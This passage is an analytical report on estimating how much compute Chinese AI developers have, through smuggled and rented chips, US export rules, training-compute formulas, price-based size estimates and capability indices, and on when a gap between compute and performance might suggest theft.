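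Even legal rentals can be hard to trace. Tom's Hardware described a Chinese AI company that brought its training data to Malaysia on hard drives. The company's Singapore subsidiary had signed the rental agreement for an earlier training run there, but the Malaysian operator later asked the company to register a local entity to avoid scrutiny. An outsider who saw only the second contract could easily have mistaken the customer for a Malaysian company.

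Cloud providers do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated upper and lower bounds on the amount. Companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity reserved for leading American developers leaves about 11 million, and a closer look at the remaining buyers reduces the total available to rent to about 9 million.

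The 9 million is an estimate of what all customers could rent, so it is little help in estimating how much Chinese companies rent. The lower bound adds up the deals with Chinese companies that journalists and others have reported, and comes to about 670,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the rentable capacity. King thinks the true number is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. But the lower bound omits unreported deals, and providers have no obligation to announce their deals.

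ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of rented compute was higher, at about a million H100-equivalents, or more than a third of China's compute. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the share at only about a fifth, but it used a new estimation model, so the change doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less. Rented chips matter more for training than that share suggests, because they are often in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that about 1.2 million H100-equivalents are rented in China's pool of compute suitable for training the most advanced models, a third of that pool.

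### The rules on renting

Until November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity as a service. In such a sale, the provider sends the customer no chip, software or technology. In October 2023, BIS barred companies from exporting advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not say whether the ban covered chips that a Chinese company would only rent. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted such rentals, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

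On 16 November 2026, BIS posted a rule that directly restricts renting compute abroad, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know the centre will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the threshold at about 758 H100s or 334 B200s. This is far too little to train a leading model in a reasonable time. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that work as one, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings.

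According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chip exports. That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. Companies also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American and the supplier reports the shipment. The rule does not apply to chips in American data centres, so a Chinese company could still rent those. It also exempts capacity used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos people see.

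BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited rentals in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's statements about past deals "contestable". It is also uncertain whether BIS has the authority to regulate rentals at all. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS supported a bill to give it this power, but Congress has not passed the bill.

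How much compute Chinese developers lose under the rule will depend on enforcement, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain, but the market reacted quickly. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported that Asian operators were trying to sell spare capacity to American customers, and that the hourly price of renting a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October. Nvidia had also reportedly told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, which may have contributed to the fall.

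The rule cannot affect compute that Chinese developers have already used, so an analyst judging a model released in 2025 or 2026 still has to allow for rented chips. Evidence of renting may be harder to find for later models, because developers that used to rent openly now have a reason to hide it, and the customer information that data centres must collect will go to chip suppliers and BIS rather than to the public.

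### Which developer has the chips

A national estimate doesn't show who used the chips, and some buyers are not AI developers. One smuggler's order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, according to Epoch AI. An analyst needs separate evidence about a model's developer to connect hidden chips to that model.

Such evidence exists for DeepSeek but is difficult to check. The news site The Information reported in late 2025 that the company was training on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. The Decoder adds that the chips had come from data centres in Southeast Asia. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official did not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. If they were in Inner Mongolia,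 someone must have smuggled them, since the United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China.

Jacobs relays a different account from people familiar with DeepSeek's operations, who said the company had stockpiled many Nvidia chips before the latest bans and so could keep training inside China. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek trained its earlier models on the old stock and added Blackwells later.

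In November 2026, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Even if he is right, his claim doesn't establish how many chips each company used, or whether it smuggled or rented them. In Moonshot's case, the White House has pointed to servers in Thailand.

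An accusation of smuggling also weakens the argument that a mismatch between a lab's compute and its model's performance indicates theft. If DeepSeek had, for illustration, 5,000 smuggled B200s, they would add about 11,000 H100-equivalents to the 20,000 H100s and H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate. This would increase its training capacity by more than half and make its model's performance correspondingly less surprising. An analyst who accuses DeepSeek of smuggling should therefore count the smuggled chips when calculating how much performance remains unexplained.

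### How much hidden supply could add

Without evidence about a particular developer, an analyst can assume that hidden compute is spread among developers in the same proportions as known chips. Each developer's count then rises by the factor

$$m = 1 + \frac{S + R}{D}$$

where S is smuggled compute, R is compute rented abroad, and D is the supply of chips that China bought legally or made itself. Epoch AI's figures imply that D was about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

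| Hidden compute included | H100-equivalents | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled, low end of the range | 290,000 | 1.2 |
| Smuggled, median | 660,000 | 1.6 |
| Smuggled, high end of the range | 1.6 million | 2.3 |
| Smuggled, median, plus King's total of reported rentals | 1.3 million | 2.1 |
| Smuggled, median, plus ChinaTalk's April estimate of rentals | 1.7 million | 2.4 |

A factor of about two would matter a lot for the hypothetical developer at the start of this report, which had a gap of 4.5 after allowing for its lag behind the frontier. Dividing 4.5 by 2.1 leaves a gap of about 2.1. If distillation also cut the compute it needed by a factor of three, as in the earlier illustration, the result would be 0.7. The developer would then have had more compute than it needed, and there would be no gap for theft to explain.

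This correction applies only when the original estimate left out hidden chips. MiniMax's published accounts already include what it pays for rented compute, so scaling up an estimate based on its spending would count the rentals twice. SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek already includes some restricted chips, the H100s. The size of the correction also depends on the year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. For 2024, CNAS's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired, which would raise a developer's count by about 11%. At the top of CNAS's range, 40%, the increase would be about two-thirds.

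Hidden chips are unlikely to be spread evenly across developers. If a developer with 24,500 known H100-equivalents received 5% of the 660,000 smuggled ones, it would gain 33,000 and have 2.3 times as much compute as outsiders had counted. If it received 10%, it would have 3.7 times as much. Another developer with the same number of known chips might have no smuggled ones.

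## Estimating a training run from the model itself

An analyst with a perfect count of a developer's chips would still have to guess how much of that hardware went into any one model. The analyst can also estimate a training run's compute from the model's size and the amount of text used to train it. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights with a technical report, so anyone can check the size and read how much text the developer says it used. The estimate covers the whole training run wherever the chips were, including any the developer smuggled or rented.

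### Counting the operations

The formula C ≈ 6NT comes from counting the operations a chip performs for each token during training. To produce the model's prediction, the chip performs two operations for each parameter the token passes through: it multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the result to a running total. The chip then works backwards through the model's layers to trace the error in the prediction. In each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, because the calculations for the layer before use that second result. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the prediction did, so the backward pass adds about four per parameter, for a total of six. Updating the parameters adds almost nothing, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, because developers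 do it once for a large batch of tokens.

The formula leaves out some of the compute used for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the text rather than the number of parameters. For passages of about 4,000 tokens, which are common in pre-training, it adds roughly 5 to 10% to the estimate for the models discussed here.

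A much larger error comes from using the wrong number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. An analyst who put the total into the formula would overestimate the training compute by a factor of 18, and might conclude that DeepSeek could not have trained the model on its known chips.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The count is therefore

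$$6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

### Checking the count against chip hours

The other method uses the hardware. An analyst multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the utilisation:

$$C = n \times t \times s \times u$$

This is the chip-count formula without the share f, because the developer reported only the chip time used for this run.

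DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800 hours for pre-training. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format, so chips running at full speed for that long would complete about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. The operation count was 3.3 × 10^24, so if both of DeepSeek's figures are right, its chips averaged about 35% of their 16-bit peak.

That is an ordinary result. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs. Among older models, OpenAI's GPT-3 reached about 25% and Google's LaMDA 56.5%. Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, is more recent and is dense, with 70 billion parameters. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments that collects published training figures, lists it at about 15 trillion tokens and 6 million hours on H200s, which have the same peak speed. Those figures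 imply 29%.

The number format complicates the comparison. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. Utilisation measured against that peak was only 17%. But DeepSeek kept attention and several other parts of the model in more precise formats, so the fair benchmark lies somewhere between the two peaks. The H800's slow connections also slowed the run. According to the technical report, communication between chips would have taken about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek wrote software to do both at once. A figure between 17 and 35% is believable for such a run and falls within the 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese developers.

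The two methods use different facts about the same run, so a false figure in one would often make their estimates disagree. If DeepSeek had claimed to train V3 in 400,000 chip hours, its chips would have had to run faster than their 8-bit peak. If it had reported its hours correctly but secretly used three times as much text as it reported, the chips would have averaged slightly more than their 16-bit peak. That is conceivable with 8-bit arithmetic but far better than other developers achieve.

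The check wouldn't catch a developer who lied carefully. Anyone can count the parameters in the released weights, but outsiders can't count the tokens or the hours, so a developer could report a third of each and the figures would still agree. Agreement between the figures makes the published run plausible but doesn't prove that it was the whole run.

In another check, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted the number of tokens from a rule of thumb of 20 per parameter instead of using DeepSeek's count. It arrived at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip hours, and calls the agreement with DeepSeek's report "remarkably good". Some of that agreement is probably luck, because the rule comes from research on dense models and the paper applied it to DeepSeek's total parameters rather than the active ones. For Apertus, the same rule predicts 1.4 trillion tokens,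 about a tenth of the number its developers report.

### Kimi K2

Moonshot's Kimi K2, the predecessor of the model that drew the accusation in July 2026, took a similar amount of compute to DeepSeek-V3. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, gives 32.6 billion active parameters out of 1.04 trillion, and 15.5 trillion training tokens:

$$6 \times 32.6 \times 10^{9} \times 15.5 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.0 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

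The report also describes training on 460 billion tokens towards the end of the run. If the 15.5 trillion tokens don't already include these, adding them raises the compute estimate by 3%. Using total instead of active parameters would raise it 32-fold.

An analyst cannot repeat the V3 cross-check for K2. Moonshot says it used H800s, but its description of the cluster gives neither the number of chips nor the running time, so the analyst can only use the formula to estimate the chip-hours. Moonshot did not use 8-bit arithmetic, so at 30 to 50% of 16-bit peak the run would have taken 1.7 to 2.8 million H800 hours, or 35 to 58 days on a cluster the size of DeepSeek's. That is not implausible for a company of Moonshot's size, but the estimate depends entirely on Moonshot's own token count.

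### What the $5.6 million paid for

Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of the $5.576 million DeepSeek reported for V3. Extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000 GPU hours, or $238,000, and post-training took 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000.

Some of the earlier experiments that the figure leaves out were large. To test its 8-bit method, DeepSeek trained two versions of a model similar to DeepSeek-V2, one in 8-bit and one in 16-bit, on about a trillion tokens each. DeepSeek-V2 has 21 billion active parameters, so by the 6NT formula this one test took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, close to 8% of the compute for V3's pre-training.

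The tiny sum for post-training is also misleading. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly with examples from one of its own R1 models, and V3's official training figure excludes the compute used to develop that model. The figure also excludes salaries and hardware purchases. At the prices Epoch AI uses for the H800, the 2,048 chips in the cluster would have cost $51 to $72 million.

People nevertheless compared the figure with much broader estimates of what other developers spend. Even *LLMs4All* (2025), an academic survey of language models, compares it with $50 to $100 million for GPT-4 and concludes that V3 was significantly cheaper to train. V3 was probably cheaper, but GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier, when developers had slower chips and less efficient methods. Comparing the figure with OpenAI's whole research budget would be worse, and could make a difference in accounting look like a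 sign of theft.

Other developers publish even narrower figures. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists $530,000 for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, but that covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s. Before that stage, MiniMax took a model it had already trained and pre-trained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 46 billion active parameters, the additional pre-training took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. At 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $3.3 million, six times the published figure, not including the cost of training the original model.

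### Estimating closed models from price and speed

To find a mismatch, an analyst also needs to know how much compute was used to train the rival's model, but leading American developers do not publish their models' parameter counts or training token counts. Outsiders can see the price a developer charges per output token and how fast the tokens arrive, both of which depend on the model's size.

Generating a token takes only the forward calculation, which is two operations per active parameter. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and sustains at most 70% of its peak speed. On those assumptions, the arithmetic for a million tokens from DeepSeek-V3 costs about three cents. Erdil's full cost model gives $1.10, because the chips spend most of their time reading the model's parameters from memory for every step and, when the model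 is spread over many chips, exchanging results in every layer.

A provider can lower the cost by answering many customers at once, since the chips then read the parameters once for the whole group, but each customer's answer arrives more slowly. An analyst therefore has to look at price and speed together. A low price alone could mean a small model or a large one that the provider serves slowly to big groups. A model that is both cheap and fast is probably small, unless the provider is selling at a loss.

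Speed gives an approximate upper limit on size. Splitting a model over more chips shortens the time for reading parameters but lengthens the time for communication, so beyond a certain number of chips the model gets slower again. For dense models, Erdil finds that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Providers using Nvidia chips served a model with 8 billion parameters at about 400 tokens a second. The rule then predicts 135 tokens a second for 70 billion parameters and 56 for 405 billion, which was consistent with the speeds the best providers reached. Turned round, the rule becomes

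$$N_{\max} \approx 8\ \text{billion} \times \left(\frac{400}{v}\right)^{2}$$

where v is the speed in tokens per second. A dense model that runs at 100 tokens a second should have at most about 130 billion parameters.

Because the speed is squared, a small misunderstanding about how the provider runs the model can cause a large error in the estimate. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. By Erdil's calculation, this doubles the speed of the 405-billion-parameter model at roughly the same cost. An analyst who didn't know the provider had doubled its speed would set the limit four times too low. Not knowing that the provider used faster chips would also make the limit too low.

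Mixtures of experts are harder still. Different customers' tokens need different experts, so a large group of requests forces the chips to read nearly all the parameters, including those that any one token doesn't use. Erdil's estimates for three models with known sizes show the result:

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
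| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 116 | $1.10 |

An analyst who assumed that DeepSeek-V3 was dense would estimate somewhat under 400 billion parameters from its cost and near 70 billion from its speed. Training compute depends on the 37 billion parameters active for each token, so even the closer estimate is about twice too high.

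The price also includes a markup that outsiders don't know. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti found in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* that models with more parameters tend to have higher prices, and they used models of known size to estimate the size of closed ones. But the developer of a closed model can charge more than its costs suggest, since nobody else sells the same model. Epoch AI also cautions that prices do not necessarily reflect the cost of running a model.

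*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) applied this reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-4o. At the time, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and delivered 100 to 150 tokens a second. The older GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and ran at 55 tokens a second at most. Erdil inferred that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of the original GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters in total, and warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

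Estimating training compute requires two more guesses. GPT-4o might be dense, or it might use only a quarter of its parameters for each token. The number of training tokens is also unknown, and the rule of 20 per parameter is not a reliable way to estimate it. DeepSeek used 400 tokens per active parameter and Moonshot about 475, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards. If OpenAI used between 10 and 30 trillion tokens, the lowest estimate is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, from 25 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The highest is 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, from 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, which is 48 times as much.

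DeepSeek's report describes V3 as comparable to GPT-4o. On these guesses, GPT-4o's training run used between half and 22 times as much compute as V3's. The top of that range would look like a glaring mismatch, while the bottom would mean that DeepSeek was less efficient than OpenAI.

When even price and speed help little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its test scores. It fits curves to models whose compute and scores are both known, then reads off the compute that usually goes with the new model's scores. Such an estimate is useless for detecting a mismatch, because it assumes that the model performs as its compute would predict. Epoch AI says to exclude these estimates from studies of how compute relates to performance. An analyst who takes a rival's compute from a database should check how that figure was estimated.

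### What the estimates leave out

An operation count based on pre-training tokens leaves out reinforcement learning. In that stage the model generates many attempts at each task, which takes two operations per active parameter for every token. Training on an attempt takes another six. Attempts that the developer discards also use compute, but they never become training tokens. Moonshot says it scaled up reinforcement learning for K2, and the count of 3.0 × 10^24 operations leaves it out. For MiniMax-M1, this stage took about 258,000 chip hours, or 9% of the total DeepSeek reported for V3.

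Chip hours include reinforcement learning if the developer reports them, but the usual utilisation rate then no longer applies. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has about 5 billion active parameters and took 2.1 million H100 hours to train. At 30 to 50% utilisation, the 6NT formula implies 75 to 125 trillion training tokens, at least five times as many as DeepSeek, Moonshot or the makers of Apertus used. More likely, OpenAI spent many of the hours on reinforcement learning, or the chips ran far below 30% of their peak. An analyst who applied the standard rate would overestimate the compute.

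Many developers also use models to write training text. Moonshot had a language model rephrase documents about general knowledge and mathematics so that K2 could learn more from the same material. Moonshot also generated tens of thousands of examples of software agents using tools. Writing a token takes a third as many operations as training on it if both models have the same number of active parameters. A model of that size could write the whole training set and add only a third to the operation count. The increase could be larger if the developer used a much bigger model or discarded most of what it wrote.

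The compute used in failed runs is harder to bound. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint while training V3, and Moonshot reports that K2's training was free of sudden jumps in error. Both statements concern the run that succeeded. An earlier attempt that a developer abandoned would not appear in the token count or the reported hours.

A reused base model can cause the largest error. Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, openly builds on Meta's Llama. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, its developers added 200 billion tokens of pre-training, or about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Meta had already trained the base model on about 15 trillion tokens, 75 times as many. Someone who counted only the later training would find an enormous mismatch between compute and performance, even though the developers had taken nothing improperly. Epoch AI includes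 the base model's compute in its totals, but it can do so only when it knows that a base model was used.

Leaving these operations out of the count makes a developer look more efficient than it was. If the suspect and the rival use similar shares of their compute for post-training and generating data, some of the error cancels when their figures are compared. It doesn't cancel if the analyst leaves these operations out of the suspect's count but includes them in the rival's.

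### How large the errors are

The size of the error depends mostly on what the developer has published. When the error is a factor of three, the true value can be up to three times higher or lower than the estimate.

| What the analyst has | Main uncertainty | Error factor for the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable figures for active parameters and tokens | Attention | About 1.1 |
| Chip hours and number format | Utilisation between 15 and 50% | About 1.8 |
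| Chip hours without the number format | Peak speed | Up to 4 |
| Price and output speed | Active share and token count | About 7 in the GPT-4o example |
| Second-hand reports about hardware and duration | Nearly everything | About 31 |

The last figure is Epoch AI's band for its most speculative estimates, which include the one for GPT-4. Epoch AI uses a factor of 10 for estimates that need some ambiguous assumptions, and a factor of three for its most reliable ones. It intends each band to contain the true value nine times out of ten. For a well-documented model, its factor of three is a more sensible allowance than the 1.1 in the table, which assumes that the developer reported everything correctly. When a developer publishes both kinds of figure, Epoch AI prefers the operation count because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

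A mismatch is a ratio of two estimates, so it is less certain than either of them. If each estimate is within a factor of 3 nine times out of ten and their errors are independent, the ratio is within a factor of about 4.7 nine times out of ten. The 4.5-fold gap for the hypothetical developer above would fall just inside that margin. If the rival's model is closed and the estimate of its training compute is only accurate to within a factor of 10, the margin for the ratio grows to about 13.

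## What performance a given amount of compute should buy

To judge whether a model is suspiciously good, an analyst needs to know both how much compute the developer used and how well models normally perform with that much compute. Scaling laws predict performance on one technical measure, the error a model makes when it predicts text. For measures closer to practical usefulness, analysts have to compare test scores across models, which gives much rougher estimates.

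### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that comes next in a text. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by roughly the same percentage, so developers could predict the loss of a much larger model from a few small experiments.

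Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models rather than on more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should instead increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same compute. Anyone who expected equal compute to give equal performance would have seen a mismatch, but it arose only because DeepMind had divided its compute better between parameters and tokens.

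Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results for dense models in a formula, where N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens:

$$\text{loss} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{T^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla. Ten times as much compute, used to increase parameters and tokens by the same factor, would lower that to 1.86. Nobody can tell from this 4% reduction whether the larger model will fix more software bugs or answer more chemistry questions.

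Loss is also a poor basis for comparing companies' models. It depends on the text used for the measurement and on how each model splits text into tokens. Post-training can make a model far more useful without lowering its loss. Analysts who suspect theft therefore use test scores.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark, or standard test for AI models, is useful for a few years at most, because every good model eventually scores near 100% on it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks of varying difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, which develops some of the models on the index, funded the paper behind the method, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

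Not every model has taken every test, so a simple average would favour models that took the easy ones. Epoch AI uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

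$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as models improve. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes between models close to its difficulty much better than WeirdML does, but it is less useful for models far above or below that level, which all score near 100% or zero.

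Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the observed scores. The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It intends a ten-point step to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The index is calculated only from benchmark scores, with no assumption about how capability relates to compute. An analyst can therefore compare it with compute estimates without circular reasoning, as long as those estimates were not also derived from benchmark scores.

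Epoch AI revised the index on 4 November 2026, according to its *Publications*. The new version uses a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best estimate. Epoch AI made the change to better justify its estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). The published score is now the average of the plausible values, with a 90% interval around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their scores, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. A model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to get a score.

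The new version's Bayesian model cannot handle scores of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI counts them as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. Under the formula, a model on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI needs to be about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty for an expected score of 99.9%, but about 44 points above it for 99.99%. The problem would mostly affect the strongest models, which get the most perfect scores and are the baseline analysts use to measure how far others lag.

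Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record was 174 by 11 November, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Most published comparisons between Chinese and American models use the older version of the index, and analysts shouldn't mix scores from the two versions.

### How much models with similar compute differ

Epoch AI also publishes compute estimates for some of the models on its index. This selection comes from a 2026 edition that predates the revision:

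| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 (122–134) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 (140–148) |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 (139–148) |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 (144–154) |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 146 (142–153) |
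| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 (135–148) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 (146–158) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 (145–155) |

Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b are the closest pair here to a controlled comparison. They came out within two weeks of each other and used almost the same amount of compute, but their scores are five points apart. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress at the frontier. The intervals overlap considerably, so some of the difference may be measurement error.

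Differences in compute between models with similar scores are much larger. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4, although Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot used 86 times less compute than xAI. That mismatch looks less extreme when Grok 4 is compared with GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later with a higher score and an estimated 7.6 times less compute. Few people would conclude that OpenAI had stolen from xAI. More likely, xAI got unusually little performance from its compute, or the estimates are wrong. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative, a category for which it allows an error of about a factor of 30.

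An analyst can make a Chinese developer look more or less suspicious by choosing a different American model for the comparison. The updated DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute. In an earlier edition of the data, Epoch AI rated the original R1 equal to xAI's Grok 3, which had used 88 times as much compute as R1.

Some of the scatter comes from post-training. The same edition contains two versions of Qwen3-235B, from April and July 2025. Both have a compute estimate of 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the July version scored six points higher. Either Alibaba's additional training took very little compute or the estimate leaves it out.

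The relationship between compute and performance also changes over time. GPT-4 used at least 3.6 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120b or any of the three Chinese models in the table, but all four scored at least about 15 points higher. An analyst who based expectations on models from 2023 would find nearly every good model of 2025 suspicious, including OpenAI's. Reasoning models account for part of the change. Since they appeared in September 2024, the best score overall has risen more than twice as fast as the best score among models that don't reason at length, which has risen six points a year.

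Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute figures for closed models are scarce, especially for recent ones. An analyst looking for a mismatch therefore often compares a fairly well-documented Chinese model with a rough guess about an American one.

### How far Chinese models lag behind

Because compute predicts performance so poorly, analysts often start with time instead. They ask how long ago the American frontier reached the Chinese model's level, then estimate how much compute a frontier model used at that time. The answer depends on who measures the lag and how:

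| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the American frontier since 2023 | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the closed frontier since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight models and the frontier | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 |
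| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |

The two Epoch AI figures cover different periods and groups of models. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but gpt-oss-120b is American, and Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen3-Max. The average since 2023 also includes the early period when Chinese developers were further behind. The shorter lag for open-weight models therefore does not by itself show that China has caught up by three months.

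CAISI assessed only one model, in May 2026. A result for one model can differ from the national average just because the developer had a good or bad release. Two months later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored clearly higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Comparisons of cyber skills, such as those by the UK's AI Security Institute, measure something narrower than general ability. Epoch AI keeps a separate cyber index that includes many benchmarks not in its general index. A developer that concentrates on programming could be close to the frontier on one index and far behind on the other, even if both are accurate.

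The two Kimi K3 figures show how much the choice of tests matters, since the model, the analyst and the method are the same. Both come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an article in an independent newsletter. It identifies the American models just below and just above K3 on each index and measures the time since their release. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. The Epoch index gives more weight to harder benchmarks. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one of 155.5 from the results available within days of the announcement.

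Measuring from one release to another is also imprecise because new models come out at intervals. When scaling01 fitted smooth trend lines instead, K3's estimated lag rose to 6.1 months on the Epoch index and 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index. A trend line is less sensitive to release dates, but it can hide a real breakthrough by a single developer.

Points and months also don't convert neatly. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind on average, but also eight points behind. At 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about eight points apart, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. Some of the discrepancy may arise because the frontier advances in steps. When a new model leaps ahead, the gap in points widens immediately, while a lag counted from its release starts at zero.

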